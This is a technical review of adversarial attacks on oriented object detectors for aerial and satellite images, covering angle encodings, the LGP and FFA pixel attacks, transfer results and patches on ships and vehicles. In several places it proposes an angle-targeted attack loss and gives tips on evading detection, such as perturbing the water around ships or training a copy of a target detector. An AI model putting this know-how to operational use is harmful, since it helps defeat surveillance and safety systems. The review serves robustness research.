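Doubling the angle maps half a turn of the box to a full trip around the circle, so 89° and −89° land 4° apart. *Phase-Shifting Coder* (2022) had already introduced a version with three outputs, cos(2θ + 2πk/3) for k = 0, 1 and 2. On the circle, the correct code and the code of a box whose angle is off by Δ are 2 sin Δ apart. This distance peaks at 90°, the largest possible orientation error.

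However, the network's output doesn't have to stay on the circle, so an attack can raise the loss without turning the box. If the true code is (1, 0), the output (−1, 0) turns the box by 90° and gives a smooth L1 loss of 1.5. The output (3, 0) gives the same loss but leaves the angle correct. With three outputs, adding the same amount to each also raises the loss, but the change cancels out in the decoding. An attack should therefore compute its loss on the decoded angle instead of the raw code.

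The angle is also easier to turn when the output vector is short. A sideways push of 0.3 turns the box by 8° if the vector has length 1, and by 28° if it has length 0.2, so an attacker could shorten the vector first and then push. Wei, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Fourier Series Coder*, found a similar effect when they simulated random noise. The decoded angle of PSCD, the two-frequency version of the phase-shifting coder, grew far more erratic as the vector shrank. They add that implementations often set the angle to 0° when a measure of the vector's length falls below 0.47. Such a rule would let an attacker turn the box of any ship that isn't already near 0° just by shrinking the vector.

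PSCD predicts a code for 4θ alongside the one for 2θ because squares look the same after a quarter turn. The 4θ code leaves two candidate angles 90° apart, and the 2θ code determines which one is used. An attack that corrupts only that choice would turn a long box by 90°. Wei and colleagues keep both frequencies in their own coder but use sine and cosine outputs and add a training constraint on the vector's length, which should make the choice more stable. Their evidence concerns noise added to the outputs, which is a poor test of resistance to an attacker who chooses the worst direction.

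### What experiments have tested

The closest evidence comes from rotating images. *Rethinking Boundary Discontinuity Problem for Oriented Object Detection* rotated an image of a single object through 360° in 1° steps and ran trained detectors on every copy. Detectors trained with the KLD and KFIoU losses drew tight boxes at most orientations but badly rotated ones near the boundary of the angle range. Smoothing the loss had not helped there because the network still outputs θ itself, and the correct θ jumps by 180° as the object turns through the boundary. A neural network is a continuous function, so its output can't jump and instead passes quickly through all the wrong angles in between.

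This suggests that the predicted boxes of objects near the boundary are unusually easy for an attacker to rotate, since a small change in the image already moves the predicted angle a long way. An attack that uses gradient ascent on smooth L1 is also most likely to stall or overshoot on these objects. Nobody appears to have tested either prediction with pixel perturbations. Wei and colleagues repeated the rotation test with PSCD, which followed a rectangular object smoothly but made sudden errors on a square-like one.

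Researchers also disagree about how to judge the continuity of the Gaussian losses. In *Theoretically Achieving Continuous Representation of Oriented Bounding Boxes*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues define continuity formally and check more than 20 methods. They count GWD, KLD and KFIoU as continuous in both the training target and the loss, and fault them only for ambiguous decoding. This treats the Gaussian as the network's prediction, but Yang and colleagues say in the KFIoU paper that the network predicts only the usual box offsets, including the angle. The rotation test is therefore the better guide for an attack on the network's real outputs.

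Xiao and colleagues propose an encoding with nine numbers. Five describe the upright rectangle around the object and how the oriented box fits inside it, and the other four are scores that choose among the boxes matching that description. The encoding passes all of their continuity tests, including one for whether a tiny error in the encoding causes only a tiny error in the box, but an adversarial change may be larger. One of the four boxes is the mirror image of the correct one, so an attack that changed which box scored highest could turn the predicted box for a thin ship from 30° to −30°.

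A limited search found no paper that attacks all four kinds of angle representation on otherwise similar detectors. The LGP attack in *Towards Generic and Controllable Attacks Against Object Detection* (2023) targets object detectors in general. Claims that one representation resists attack better than another are therefore based on formulas and on tests with rotation or random noise.

### What an angle-targeted test loss needs

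A fair comparison of detectors under attack needs the same angle loss for all of them. The loss should use the decoded angle, however the network encodes it, and be periodic, so that 89° and −89° count as 2° apart. The simplest choice is sin²(θ_pred − θ_true), which has no jump at ±90° and is largest when the two angles differ by 90°.

It also needs a weight for aspect ratio. The KLD weight (r − 1/r)² is available but favours extremely long objects. If the aim is to lower mAP50, a better weight comes from the breaking angle Δ_b(r), the error at which a box of that shape loses its match:

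```
L_test = Σ_i Σ_{j in M(i)} min( 1, sin²(θ_j − θ_i) / sin²Δ_b(r_i) )
```

Here i runs over the objects and M(i) is the set of predictions matched to object i. A ship with r = 5 contributes its full value of 1 once its box is 15.7° off, and the attack can then focus on other objects. Objects with r of 1.5 or less are excluded because no rotation can break their match at an IoU threshold of 0.5. At a threshold of 0.75, squares count, but their term needs sin²(2Δ) because their IoU is lowest at 45°. A study that measures angle error in degrees should use the plain sine without the cap and include compact objects.

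For detectors that classify the angle into bins, the formula needs a substitute because the decoded angle has no useful gradient. The attack can pursue the same goal by lowering the highest score among bins within Δ_b of the true angle and raising the highest score among the other bins. This avoids differentiating through the step that selects the highest-scoring bin.

The set M(i) has to stay fixed during the attack. A detector's training code normally matches predictions to objects by comparing boxes or anchors with the true box. If the attack repeats this matching at every step, a prediction that it has successfully rotated may lose its match and drop out of the loss. In transformer detectors that pair each object with exactly one prediction, the angle cost can also disturb the pairing. *Hausdorff Distance Matching with Adaptive Query Denoising for Rotated Detection Transformer* (2023)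 gives the example of a prediction at 170° for an object at 10°. The orientations are only 20° apart, but an L1 cost treats them as 160° apart. The attacker should therefore match predictions to objects once, on the clean image, and include all the predictions that cover an object well.

Finally, the tester has to measure the attack's progress by the real rotated IoU. At each step the tester decodes the boxes, computes their IoU with the true ones and keeps the attacked image that breaks the most matches, even if another image has a higher loss. The final score comes from the ordinary evaluation with fresh matching. To see how much of the damage comes from the angle, the tester can put the clean centre and side lengths back into each attacked box and compute the IoU again. A simpler check, which Smooth L1 fails, needs no detector. The tester fixes the true angle at 89°, sweeps the predicted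 angle through the whole range and sees whether the loss peaks at −1°, perpendicular to the true angle.

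## Experiments with pixel perturbations on oriented detectors

Most of the evidence on pixel perturbations against oriented detectors comes from LGP and FFA, two attacks that try to make a detector miss objects entirely. On DOTA, each lowered the mAP50 of several well-known oriented detectors from about 80 to less than 10. A limited search found no attack whose loss isolates the angle.

An angle-targeted attack could hardly lower mAP50 any further on those detectors. It might still appeal to an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed, because slightly rotated boxes around the ships in a harbour look less suspicious than no detections at all. Whether an attacker can rotate the boxes without also making the detector miss the ships is an open question, on which LGP and FFA provide only indirect evidence.

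### How LGP works

*Towards Generic and Controllable Attacks Against Object Detection* introduces LGP (local perturbations with adaptively global attacks), a white-box attack that uses only the detector's raw outputs, before non-maximum suppression. The same settings therefore work on detectors with or without anchors or a proposal stage.

For each true object, LGP picks up to ten of the detector's predictions on the clean image: the five that overlap the object most and the five with the highest class scores. At every later step, it finds the new outputs closest to those predictions and applies its loss to those outputs. On Oriented R-CNN, this gives an average of 112 targets per image, compared with about 2,000 raw proposals.

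Oriented R-CNN's mAP50 fell to 4.0 with LGP's own selection of targets, to 5.7 when the attack targeted all the raw proposals, and to 9.8 when it targeted only the final detections. When the attack targets all the proposals, objects with many of them take up most of the gradient. Targeting only the final detections leaves the detector its next-best boxes to fall back on.

The loss has three parts, and the attack changes the image to lower their sum:

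```
L = (1/N) Σ L_shape + (1/N) Σ L_loc + Σ L_cls

L_shape = d(w, w′) + d(h, h′)        with w′ = 3w and h′ = 3h
L_loc   = IoU(box, true box) − d(centre, true centre)
L_cls   = −z_background
```

Here d is the smooth L1 distance, N is the number of targets and z_background is the detector's output for "no object". For detectors without such an output, LGP uses a cross-entropy loss instead. The factor of 3 is used for DOTA. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with upright boxes, the attack shrinks boxes to a tenth of their size.

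LGP does not specifically target the angle of a box. Its L_shape term pulls each box towards one three times as long and three times as wide, with θ unchanged. A box that reached this target would have an IoU of 1/9 with the true box, whatever its aspect ratio, so the attack does not need to turn it. Only L_loc encourages a change in angle, because turning an elongated box lowers its IoU. Shifting or enlarging the box also lowers the IoU, and L_loc further encourages shifts through the distance between centres.

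The weighting also favours the class scores, because L_cls is a sum over the targets, whereas L_shape and L_loc are averages. In an image with 112 targets, pushing every prediction towards "background" counts 112 times as much as it would in an average.

LGP adds a penalty for the difference between the attacked and clean images to its attack loss, and an optimiser balances the two over 50 steps. The penalty is weakest near the centres of objects that the detector still finds, so the changes concentrate there. Once the detector no longer finds an object, the full penalty applies to its pixels again. LGP sets no limit ε on how much any pixel can change, so its results do not give accuracy at a given ε.

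### What LGP did to eight oriented detectors

The LGP experiments covered sixteen detectors, eight with upright boxes on COCO and eight with oriented boxes on DOTA. Besides Oriented R-CNN and S2A-Net, the oriented group includes three two-stage detectors. Gliding Vertex slides the corners of an upright box along its sides, RoI Transformer learns to turn upright proposals into rotated ones, and ReDet uses a network built to handle rotation. The remaining three are Rotated RetinaNet and Rotated FCOS, which are one-stage detectors, and AO2-DETR, which is a transformer.

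The table also gives results for FFA, which Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested on seven of the same designs. Each cell gives mAP50 on clean DOTA images, then under a white-box attack.

| Detector | Type | LGP: clean → attacked | FFA: clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oriented R-CNN | Two-stage | 83.3 → 4.0 | 84.1 → 3.3 |
| Gliding Vertex | Two-stage | 81.3 → 23.1 | 80.9 → 21.6 |
| RoI Transformer | Two-stage | 86.5 → 20.8 | 87.4 → 18.0 |
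| ReDet | Two-stage, rotation-equivariant | 83.3 → 22.0 | 83.5 → 19.6 |
| S2A-Net | One-stage | 81.2 → 5.2 | 81.0 → 4.5 |
| Rotated RetinaNet | One-stage | 74.7 → 10.2 | 78.9 → 8.5 |
| Rotated FCOS | One-stage | 78.7 → 4.9 | 77.6 → 9.2 |
| AO2-DETR | Transformer | 85.0 → 8.6 | not tested |

Gliding Vertex, RoI Transformer and ReDet kept about 20 points each, but much of this apparent resistance, at least for RoI Transformer, came from the attack's settings. RoI Transformer's score fell from 20.8 to 16.0 when LGP used overlap to pick 25 predictions per object instead of 5, and to 9.0 with 50. The LGP paper does not report this test for Gliding Vertex or ReDet, but it lists all three as detectors against which the default attack works poorly.

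The attack does not need the true labels. When LGP used S2A-Net's own predictions on clean images instead, mAP50 fell slightly further, from 5.2 to 4.3.

LGP also counts the predicted boxes that pass an IoU threshold of 0.75. The attack reduced this count by between 63% (Gliding Vertex) and 92% (Rotated FCOS), so most objects were left without a well-placed box, as expected from an attack aimed at "background". The attacked images would therefore be poorly suited to studying angle errors, since an object that the detector misses has no predicted angle.

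### The evidence from ordinary PGD

The same paper attacked Oriented R-CNN with PGD on the box offsets of the raw proposals. These results do have a perturbation budget, so they are easier to compare with other work.

| Budget ε | mAP50 of Oriented R-CNN | Image similarity (PSNR-B, in decibels) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 83.3 | |
| 1 | 50.7 | 47.6 |
| 2 | 30.3 | 43.9 |
| 4 | 15.1 | 38.5 |
| 8 | 10.0 | 35.2 |

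PSNR-B measures how close the attacked image is to the clean one, and higher values mean a smaller change. At ε = 1, no pixel value changes by more than the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, but the detector still lost about 40% of its mAP50.

LGP reached 4.0 at a PSNR-B of 47.3, close to the figure for PGD at ε = 1. This comparison somewhat favors LGP, because PSNR-B averages over the whole image and LGP concentrates its change on the objects. If all the change fell on a twentieth of the image, it would be about 4.5 times as large there as a change with the same total squared error spread evenly.

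The background also matters. When the PGD attack at ε = 8 could change only pixels on objects, Oriented R-CNN's mAP50 was 54.4 instead of 10.0. The same restriction raised the figure for LGP from 4.0 to 19.0. These results suggest that an attacker who controls the image file gains a great deal from being able to change the background, such as the water around a ship, as well as the objects.

At ε = 8, PGD on the box offsets did slightly more damage than PGD on the class scores, which left the detector with a score of 14.3, but it also changed the image slightly more. The result does not prove that the boxes themselves went wrong. Oriented R-CNN classifies the features inside each proposal, so a misplaced proposal can also spoil the class score. The offsets include position, size and orientation, and the published scores do not separate their effects.

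### Whether the box losses add anything

LGP's ablation (a test that adds or removes one component at a time) comes closest to isolating the effect of the box losses. On Oriented R-CNN, under a penalty spread evenly over the image, the results were as follows:

| Loss | mAP50 | Boxes passing IoU 0.75 | Visible change (FID) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 83.3 | 39,341 | |
| Class only | 21.6 | 17,319 | 0.104 |
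| Class and shape | 10.9 | 13,514 | 0.183 |
| Class, shape and location | 10.5 | 12,738 | 0.184 |

FID compares the statistics of the attacked and clean images, and lower values mean that they look more alike. Adding the shape loss halved the remaining mAP50. Adding the location loss, the only part that depends on the angle, lowered it by only 0.4. On Faster R-CNN with upright boxes, the location loss lowered mAP50 more, from 4.4 to 2.4.

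The shape loss also made the perturbation more visible. LGP has no fixed budget, so the class-only attack might have closed some of the gap if it had changed the image as much. Results from DAG, an older attack that targets only the classifier, support this suspicion. With a budget of 8, DAG lowered Oriented R-CNN's mAP50 to 4.5, nearly as low as the complete LGP did, though with a more visible change. An attacker who only wants a low mAP50 can therefore achieve it by attacking the class scores alone.

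The last part of LGP's gain came from choosing where to perturb the image. Concentrating the perturbation on objects lowered mAP50 from 11.5 to 5.7, and no longer perturbing objects that the detector had already stopped finding lowered it to 4.0.

### Had the detectors trained on the images under attack?

LGP attacked DOTA's validation images, and the paper does not say whether its detectors had been trained on them. Their scores on the unperturbed images suggest that they had. Oriented R-CNN scored 83.3 on these images, while Xie and colleagues reported 75.87 on DOTA's test images. S2A-Net scored 81.2, while Han and colleagues reported 74.12.

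Training on both the training and the validation images is common practice for this dataset. He, Ding and colleagues (2023) did so in *On the Robustness of Object Detection Models on Aerial Images*, "following the previous works", mostly with MMRotate, the software library LGP also used. This does not settle the matter, because the validation images may be easier than the test images.

If the detectors had seen these images in training, the clean scores are a few points too high and the measured drop is too large. This hardly matters for a detector that ends up at 4.0, but it matters more for those that end near 20, where one design may have fitted its training images more closely than another. The attacked scores could also be too high or too low. Detectors tend to be more confident on images they were trained on, so the same attack might hide even more objects in new images.

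FFA has a similar gap, since its description omits the part of DOTA that its data come from. The dataset contains 1,500 filtered DOTA crops, each 1,024 pixels square. FFA's clean scores are close to LGP's for most detectors.

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2023) used a cleaner protocol in *Threatening Patch Attacks on Object Detection in Optical Remote Sensing Images*. They trained their DOTA detectors on the training images alone and attacked 2,000 images sampled from the validation set. The detectors predict upright boxes and scored between 62.2 and 69.7 on clean images. Repeating the LGP experiments with this split would show how much the original figures depend on images the detectors saw in training.

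### FFA and attacks that transfer

Most of the detectors in these experiments extract their features with the same network, ResNet-50. FFA, short for "foreground feature approximation", exploits this by attacking the features directly. *FFA* describes the procedure in four steps:

1. Run the detector on the clean image and keep the predictions with a score above 0.75. Only pixels inside these boxes may change.
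2. Superimpose ten training images to make a blend that contains no recognisable object, and cut out the same regions from it.
3. Change the pixels so that the early features of each object region approach those of the matching region in the blend. The distance between them is a Kullback–Leibler divergence.
4. Add two weaker terms, each with a tenth of the weight. One steers the predictions and the other penalises visible change.

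The term in FFA's loss that changes the predictions combines a class loss, which pushes each object towards "background", with a box loss, which is the smooth L1 function of the distance between the centres of the predicted and true boxes. The box loss does not include side lengths or angle, so we learn even less about the angle from FFA than from LGP. FFA's ablation does not test the two losses separately.

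*FFA* reports slightly better results than LGP on all seven detectors, but this ranking deserves little weight. Five of the seven white-box scores it gives for LGP exactly match those in LGP's own paper, although the clean scores differ, so they may have been copied rather than measured again. FFA also changed the image more, with a distortion score of 0.85 on Oriented R-CNN against 0.22 for LGP.

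Running either attack for longer did not always make it stronger. FFA left Oriented R-CNN at 3.3 after 50 steps and at 6.8 after 100. LGP left it at 4.0 after 50 steps and at 5.2 after 150. The image became cleaner in both cases, so the penalty on visible change probably weakened the attack in the later steps. An attacker who cared only about damage would keep the most damaging image from any step.

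FFA's more useful contribution is its transfer tests, which computed perturbations on each detector and tested all the others on the perturbed images. Perturbations from Oriented R-CNN were the most damaging, with the other six detectors scoring between 14.2 and 30.2. In LGP's smaller test, perturbations from Oriented R-CNN left S2A-Net at 24.7 and AO2-DETR at 32.3. Those computed on AO2-DETR were much weaker against the other two, which still scored about 50 each. An attacker without access to the target can therefore do serious harm by guessing a similar design. These detectors were all trained on the same public dataset, though, and one that a navy trained on its own images might be harder to attack.

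FFA left Gliding Vertex at 21.6 when the attack used the detector's own gradients, but at 14.2 when it used those of Oriented R-CNN. A white-box attacker can also use images perturbed on another model, so white-box access can't make the attacker weaker. The white-box attack on Gliding Vertex probably failed to find a stronger perturbation that exists. If so, 21.6 is an upper limit on the detector's robustness to this attack, and other scores near 20 may be no more reliable.

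FFA can also steer a detector towards a chosen wrong class. The researchers tested this on UCAS-AOD, the dataset of aircraft and cars, and replaced the blend with a picture of the target class. They also reversed the aim of the box loss, so that it keeps each predicted box over the true one. When the attack tried to make Oriented R-CNN classify planes as running tracks, average precision for planes fell from 90.1 to 18.7. The detector reported 2,876 tracks in boxes that passed an IoU threshold of 0.75, compared with 3,505 planes on the clean images.

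This is the reverse of an angle-targeted attack, since the class is wrong while the box stays roughly right. It suggests that an attacker can change one of a detector's outputs and leave the others mostly unchanged, which an angle-targeted attack would also have to do. The evidence that the box stays right is weaker for its angle than for its position and size, because many airliners are nearly square in outline, and a square box can be 25° off and still meet an IoU threshold of 0.75.

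The targeted attack transferred less well, particularly for vehicles. Perturbations made with Oriented R-CNN to get vehicles labelled as running tracks left the five other detectors in this test with 60.9 to 66.3 points. When the aim was to get planes labelled as basketball courts, the same detectors scored 34.3 to 45.8 points.

### Losses that move or deform upright boxes

Two attacks on aerial detectors with upright boxes have tested box losses in more detail. These boxes have no angle, but both attacks show how a box loss can fail in practice.

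The method Sun and colleagues call a patch attack makes small changes to an object's pixels instead of using a printed pattern. It divides each object's box into a grid, selects about half of the cells and changes the pixels there by at most 10 on the 0 to 255 scale. To choose the cells, it covers each one in turn and measures how much the detector's output worsens.

Their box-drifting loss matches each box detected on the clean image to the current prediction with the highest IoU, then averages these IoUs over all the objects. The attack lowers this average until no prediction overlaps the original boxes. They designed the loss to replace one that pushes every box towards enormous coordinates. A perturbation confined to a few cells can never move the boxes that far, so the older loss keeps producing large gradients that drown out those from the class scores. The box-drifting loss stops producing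 gradients once no overlap remains.

On DIOR, mAP under the different losses was as follows:

| Detector (upright boxes) | Clean | Class loss only | With the coordinate loss | With the drifting loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 88.3 | 55.2 | 50.9 | 47.8 |
| FCOS | 87.3 | 55.8 | 52.6 | 47.0 |
| RetinaNet | 87.3 | 42.9 | 42.6 | 39.6 |

Adding the drifting loss to the class loss helped by 3 to 9 points on all three detectors. Here the budget is the same in every column, so the gain is better evidence that box losses help than LGP's ablation is.

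The same loss, computed with rotated IoU on an oriented detector, would not make a good attack on the angle. Shifting the box of a 100 × 20 pixel ship sideways by 20 pixels reduces the IoU to zero, whereas rotating it about its centre never reduces the IoU below 0.11. A loss that rewards zero overlap would eventually push the box off the ship instead of turning it. An attacker targeting the angle has to keep the centre and side lengths fixed, or at least leave them out of the loss.

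Dai et al. (2024), in *An adversarial example attack method based on predicted bounding box adaptive deformation*, attacked YOLOv4 and YOLOv5 with a loss that distorts the shape of the predicted box. Their method, ADM, compares the sides of the predicted box with those of the true box, stretches the longer side and shrinks the shorter one. They added this loss to the usual position, class and confidence losses, and ran the attack for ten steps with a perturbation budget of 6.

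On NWPU VHR-10, a dataset of ten object classes, YOLOv4 scored 89.52 on clean images. An iterative gradient attack without the deformation loss lowered the score to 3.08, and adding the loss lowered it further to 0.80. The gains on YOLOv5 were generally smaller. On the same dataset, for example, adding the loss lowered the score from 7.14 to 6.56. Part of the improvement may come from tuning. For YOLOv4, the researchers tried weights for the deformation loss from 0 to 9.9 in steps of 0.1 and reported the best result, tuning and scoring on the same images. With one combination of the other weights, the deformation loss helped only when its weight was between 1.7 and 3.3.

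The results by class are more informative than the average. Deformation lowered the scores for tennis courts from 9.10 to 0.12 and for baseball diamonds from 7.72 to 0.93, but raised them for vehicles from 0.28 to 2.19 and for storage tanks from 0.25 to 1.62. In the PGD version of the attack, the score for vehicles rose from 0.33 to 8.79. Dai et al. attribute the increases to dense packing. In a full car park, a distorted box can land on the neighbouring car, and the evaluation then counts it as a correct detection of that car.

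In the row of moored ships, which are parallel and equal in size, turning a box about its centre can't backfire by accidentally matching a neighbour. The long axis of a ship's original box divides the plane in two, and each neighbour lies entirely on one side. That line still cuts the turned box into equal halves, so a neighbour can overlap at most half of it. The IoU is therefore at most 1/3, below the 0.5 threshold. A rotation combined with a sideways shift could produce a match, so the problem that Dai et al. found would return if the attack failed to hold the centre still.

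### Does a rotation-equivariant network help?

An ordinary convolutional network handles shifts of an object well but has to learn each orientation separately. A rotation-equivariant network applies its filters in several orientations, so that turning the image turns the features in a predictable way:

```
f(R x) = R f(x)
```

Here x is the image, f is the network and R is one of the rotations built into the network. When R acts on features, it also reorders their channels. ReDet combines such a network with a sampling step that removes the object's rotation, so the classifier receives nearly the same features whichever way a ship points. RoI Transformer also samples along the rotated box, but He and colleagues note that its features are not truly rotation-invariant.

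There is some evidence that this design helps with ordinary image damage. He and colleagues built two benchmarks from DOTA's test images. The first, DOTA-C, applies 19 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity each, including sensor noise, blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression. The second, DOTA-Cloudy, adds clouds that the researchers extracted from real Landsat 8 satellite images. They trained eleven oriented detectors on clean images and measured how much of the clean score each kept:

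```
mPC = mean AP50 over all corruptions and severities
rPC = mPC / AP50 on clean images
```

They concluded that rotation-invariant modelling and stronger backbones both make detectors more robust to image corruption. They left out adversarial perturbations because they considered corruption more common in practice.

ReDet has no such advantage under the white-box attacks. Under LGP it kept 26% of its clean mAP50, between Gliding Vertex at 28% and RoI Transformer at 24%, neither of which has an equivariant network. Under FFA, Gliding Vertex kept 27%, ReDet 23% and RoI Transformer 21%.

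The transfer results look better for ReDet. It was the hardest target for perturbations from four of the six other detectors:

| Detector on which FFA computed the perturbation | mAP50 of ReDet | Mean mAP50 of the other five targets |
|---|---|---|
| Oriented R-CNN | 30.2 | 18.5 |
| Gliding Vertex | 52.8 | 28.7 |
| RoI Transformer | 55.0 | 28.8 |
| S2A-Net | 55.4 | 43.6 |
| Rotated RetinaNet | 44.9 | 46.9 |
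| Rotated FCOS | 41.7 | 39.7 |

This probably reflects a difference between networks more than any resistance in ReDet. FFA lists ResNet-50 as the backbone of all seven detectors, but He and colleagues point out that ReDet uses a rotation-equivariant version of that network with its own feature pyramid. An attack on the early features of ordinary ResNet-50 works best on other detectors that share them. If that is the reason, perturbations computed on ReDet should also do badly on the other detectors, and they do. They left the other six with an average of 53.9, compared with 34.4 for perturbations passed between those six. An attacker who knew that the target was ReDet could avoid the mismatch by training a copy of it.

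The equation above explains why equivariance offers no protection by itself. It relates the network's output on an image to its output on a rotated copy of the same image, and it places no limit on how much the output changes when someone adds a perturbation δ. In fact it carries a successful attack from one heading to another:

```
f(R x + R δ) = f(R (x + δ)) = R f(x + δ)
```

If a perturbation δ hides a ship that points north, δ turned by 90° hides the same ship when it points east. The turn only rearranges pixels, so the perturbation stays within the same budget ε. An attack that gives the predicted box an angle error of 20° still causes a 20° error after the turn.

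Robustness to clouds or noise doesn't imply robustness to attack either, because such corruption doesn't depend on the detector's weights, whereas an attacker uses them to choose the most harmful direction for every pixel. If a detector's score for a ship were a weighted sum of the 6,000 colour values in a 100 × 20 pixel box, with weights of equal size, random changes of ±ε would mostly cancel. They would typically shift the score by √6,000, or about 77, times ε times the size of a weight. An attacker who matched every change to the sign of its weight would shift it by 6,000 times the same product. Real detectors aren't linear and their weights vary, but the same gap allows a detector to cope with visible noise and still fail at ε = 1. mPC can't reveal this because it averages over 19 corruptions, none of which targets the detector's weak points.

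Neither the LGP nor the FFA experiments compared Gaussian, periodic and other angle losses with the rest of the detector unchanged, and neither included HRSC2016, a dataset of mostly long, thin ships.

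## Experiments with patches on directional targets

Researchers have tested adversarial patches on cars, ships and aircraft seen from above, almost always to make the detector miss the object. A limited search found no patch optimised to rotate a predicted box. Many of the tested detectors predict upright boxes, so they have no angle to attack. Orientation still matters because a patch fixed to a vehicle turns with it, and the patch's effect can depend on which way the vehicle points.

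### The heading of the target and of the pattern

A car has a heading, and so does the pattern on its roof, because optimised patterns are rarely symmetrical. Let θ be the car's heading in the image, measured over 360° in this case, and φ the angle of the pattern in the image. The angle of the pattern relative to the car is then

```
ρ = φ − θ
```

If a drone above the car turns by 40°, φ and θ both change by 40° and ρ stays the same. But the pattern then appears at a different angle in the image, and unless the detector's network is rotation-equivariant, a pattern that hides the car at φ = 0° may have little effect at φ = 90°.

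Many tests are digital, meaning that researchers paste the pattern into existing images. The way they paste it determines which angles they test:

| Placement of the pattern | Angle in the image (φ) | Angle relative to the car (ρ) |
|---|---|---|
| Pasted square to the image's edges | Always 0° | Changes with the car's heading |
| Pasted at a random angle | Changes | Changes |
| Fixed to a real car | Changes with the car's heading and the camera | Always the same |

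Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2024) argue in *DGA* that earlier attacks assumed a fixed alignment between the patch and the camera, and that the resulting patches lose effectiveness in real aerial images. Pasting patches at random angles avoids this assumption but makes the task harder than necessary, because the pattern has to work for every combination of φ and ρ, even though a pattern on a real roof has only one value of ρ.

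Most measurements of how rotation affects patches were made at ground level. *Breaking the Illusion* (2024) reports tests of patches rotated about three axes and concludes that the attack works fairly well up to 30°, though results varied by object. For rotation about one axis, the detector's confidence score for a person was 0.19 with the patch unturned, 0.37 at −30° and 0.64 at −60°. Its score for a tennis racket rose from 0.13 to 0.77 at 30°. In *MVPatch* (2023), a patch carried by a volunteer succeeded in 39.5% of cases at 0° and in fewer as the angle grew, and two rival patches did better at 90°.

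Part of this loss probably comes from foreshortening, since a flat pattern turned 60° away from the camera appears at half its width. A drone camera pointing straight down captures a roof pattern at full width whatever the car's heading, so only the pattern's orientation in the image changes. Ground-level results are therefore a better guide to oblique drone images than to vertical ones.

*AngleRoCL* (2025) describes a more thorough test that uses patches at every degree from −90° to 90°, five detectors, and scenes from car-mounted cameras. An overhead version would need to cover the full 360° because a drone can approach from any side.

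### The Direction-Guided Attack

The Direction-Guided Attack (DGA) of Zhou and colleagues uses each vehicle's labelled heading to keep ρ constant whenever it pastes the patch onto a vehicle. The optimisation then covers the views that a camera could really have of a patched vehicle. The loss has three terms, which lower the detector's confidence in the target, keep the colours printable and keep the pattern smooth. The attack therefore succeeds when the detector misses the vehicle, and no term in the loss rewards a wrong angle.

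This procedure needs labels that show which end of the vehicle is the front, and ordinary oriented boxes do not record this. If cars pointed both ways equally often, patches placed using ordinary boxes would be backwards on about half the cars.

Zhou and colleagues made a dataset, SJTU-4K, whose boxes record the angle over the full 360°. They flew a small drone over 20 scenes on a university campus, including streets and car parks, at nine heights from 20 to 120 metres, and varied the camera's direction and downward tilt. They cut the 4,000 × 2,260 pixel images into 1,024 × 1,024 tiles, which gave 10,260 training images with 57,172 cars and 6,345 test images with 19,969 cars.

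The range of altitudes matters as much as the range of headings. With the same lens pointing straight down, a car photographed from 120 metres is a sixth as long in pixels as one photographed from 20 metres, and the patch on its roof covers 1/36 as many pixels. *EVD4UAV* (2024) tested this on a different set of drone images of vehicles, using one white-box and two black-box patch attacks (a black-box attack doesn't use the model's internals). The three target detectors included YOLOv8 and Faster R-CNN, which predict upright boxes in their standard versions. The patches could hide vehicles, but none of the attacks worked reliably across altitudes.

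Zhou and colleagues tested DGA physically on scaled-down and full-size targets and say the results showed its superiority. The project page lists no success rates or detectors, so it can't support a comparison with other patches. It also doesn't specify whether the detectors predicted oriented boxes. The rotated labels in SJTU-4K don't show that they did, because the evaluation needs those labels to place the patch correctly whatever kind of box the detector predicts.

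DGA should be easier to carry out against a rotation-equivariant detector such as ReDet, because a patch that hides a car from one camera heading would also hide it from the others, at least for the rotations built into the network. No patch experiment appears to have tested this.

### Patches on ships

A wrong angle does more damage for ships than for other directional targets, but the main ship-patch experiment used detectors that don't predict angles. *Adversarial Patch Attack for Ship Detection via Localized Augmentation* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) trained three sizes of YOLOv5 on HRSC2016, a harbour dataset of mostly long, thin ships. The dataset has both upright and oriented labels, but standard YOLOv5 predicts upright boxes, and the results include no angle measurements. The attack lowers the highest confidence score in the image, so it succeeds when the detector misses a ship.

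The table gives average precision at an IoU threshold of 0.5. The random patch is a control that shows how much precision falls just from covering part of the ship.

| Detector | No patch | Random patch | Optimised patch | Attack success rate of optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5-M (largest) | 99.0 | 92.7 | 38.5 | 54.1% |
| YOLOv5-S | 99.0 | 88.3 | 38.5 | 49.3% |
| YOLOv5-N (smallest) | 99.0 | 88.8 | 30.9 | 58.0% |

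The random patch lowered the detectors' scores by 6 to 11 points and the optimised patch lowered them by 60 or more, so most of the drop came from the optimised pattern. The starting score of 99.0 is probably not ordinary accuracy, because the same three detectors scored between 94.8 and 96.9 in their initial evaluation. The test may have treated each detector's own detections on images without the patch as the correct answers. In that case, the figures show how many ships the patch hid that the detector would otherwise have found.

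Liu and colleagues mainly tested whether simulated weather, blur and brightness changes make a patch stronger when they affect only the ships instead of the whole image. On YOLOv5-M, the success rate rose from 42.0% with no such changes to 49.3% with changes to the whole image and 54.1% with changes to the ships alone. The smaller models showed little benefit, as the success rate rose by 1.1 points on YOLOv5-S and fell by 0.8 points on YOLOv5-N.

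Patches computed on one size of YOLOv5 succeeded against the other sizes in roughly 31% to 50% of cases. The table of results gives 49.9% for patches made on YOLOv5-M and tested on YOLOv5-N, but this figure is doubtful because the gain described in the text implies 39.7%. All three models share one basic design, so these results provide little evidence about whether the patches would work on a detector such as Oriented R-CNN.

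The detector still found about half of the ships, and Liu and colleagues consider the attack weak compared with patch attacks on everyday photographs. They attribute this to the size of ships, since a small patch on a large hull leaves most of the ship's important features visible. This is plausible, but they don't report success rates by ship size. The position of the patch may also matter. They varied it at random during optimisation and left searching for better positions to future work.

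They scaled the patch to each ship's bounding box, which raises a further problem for directional targets. An upright box around a 100 × 20 pixel ship covers 2,000 pixels when the ship is parallel to the image's edge and 7,200 when it lies at 45°. A patch scaled to the area of the upright box would be almost twice as wide on the diagonal ship, even though a painted pattern keeps its size. If the experiment used upright boxes, the patch had an unrealistic advantage at some headings. Readers can't check this because the paper doesn't report success rates by heading.

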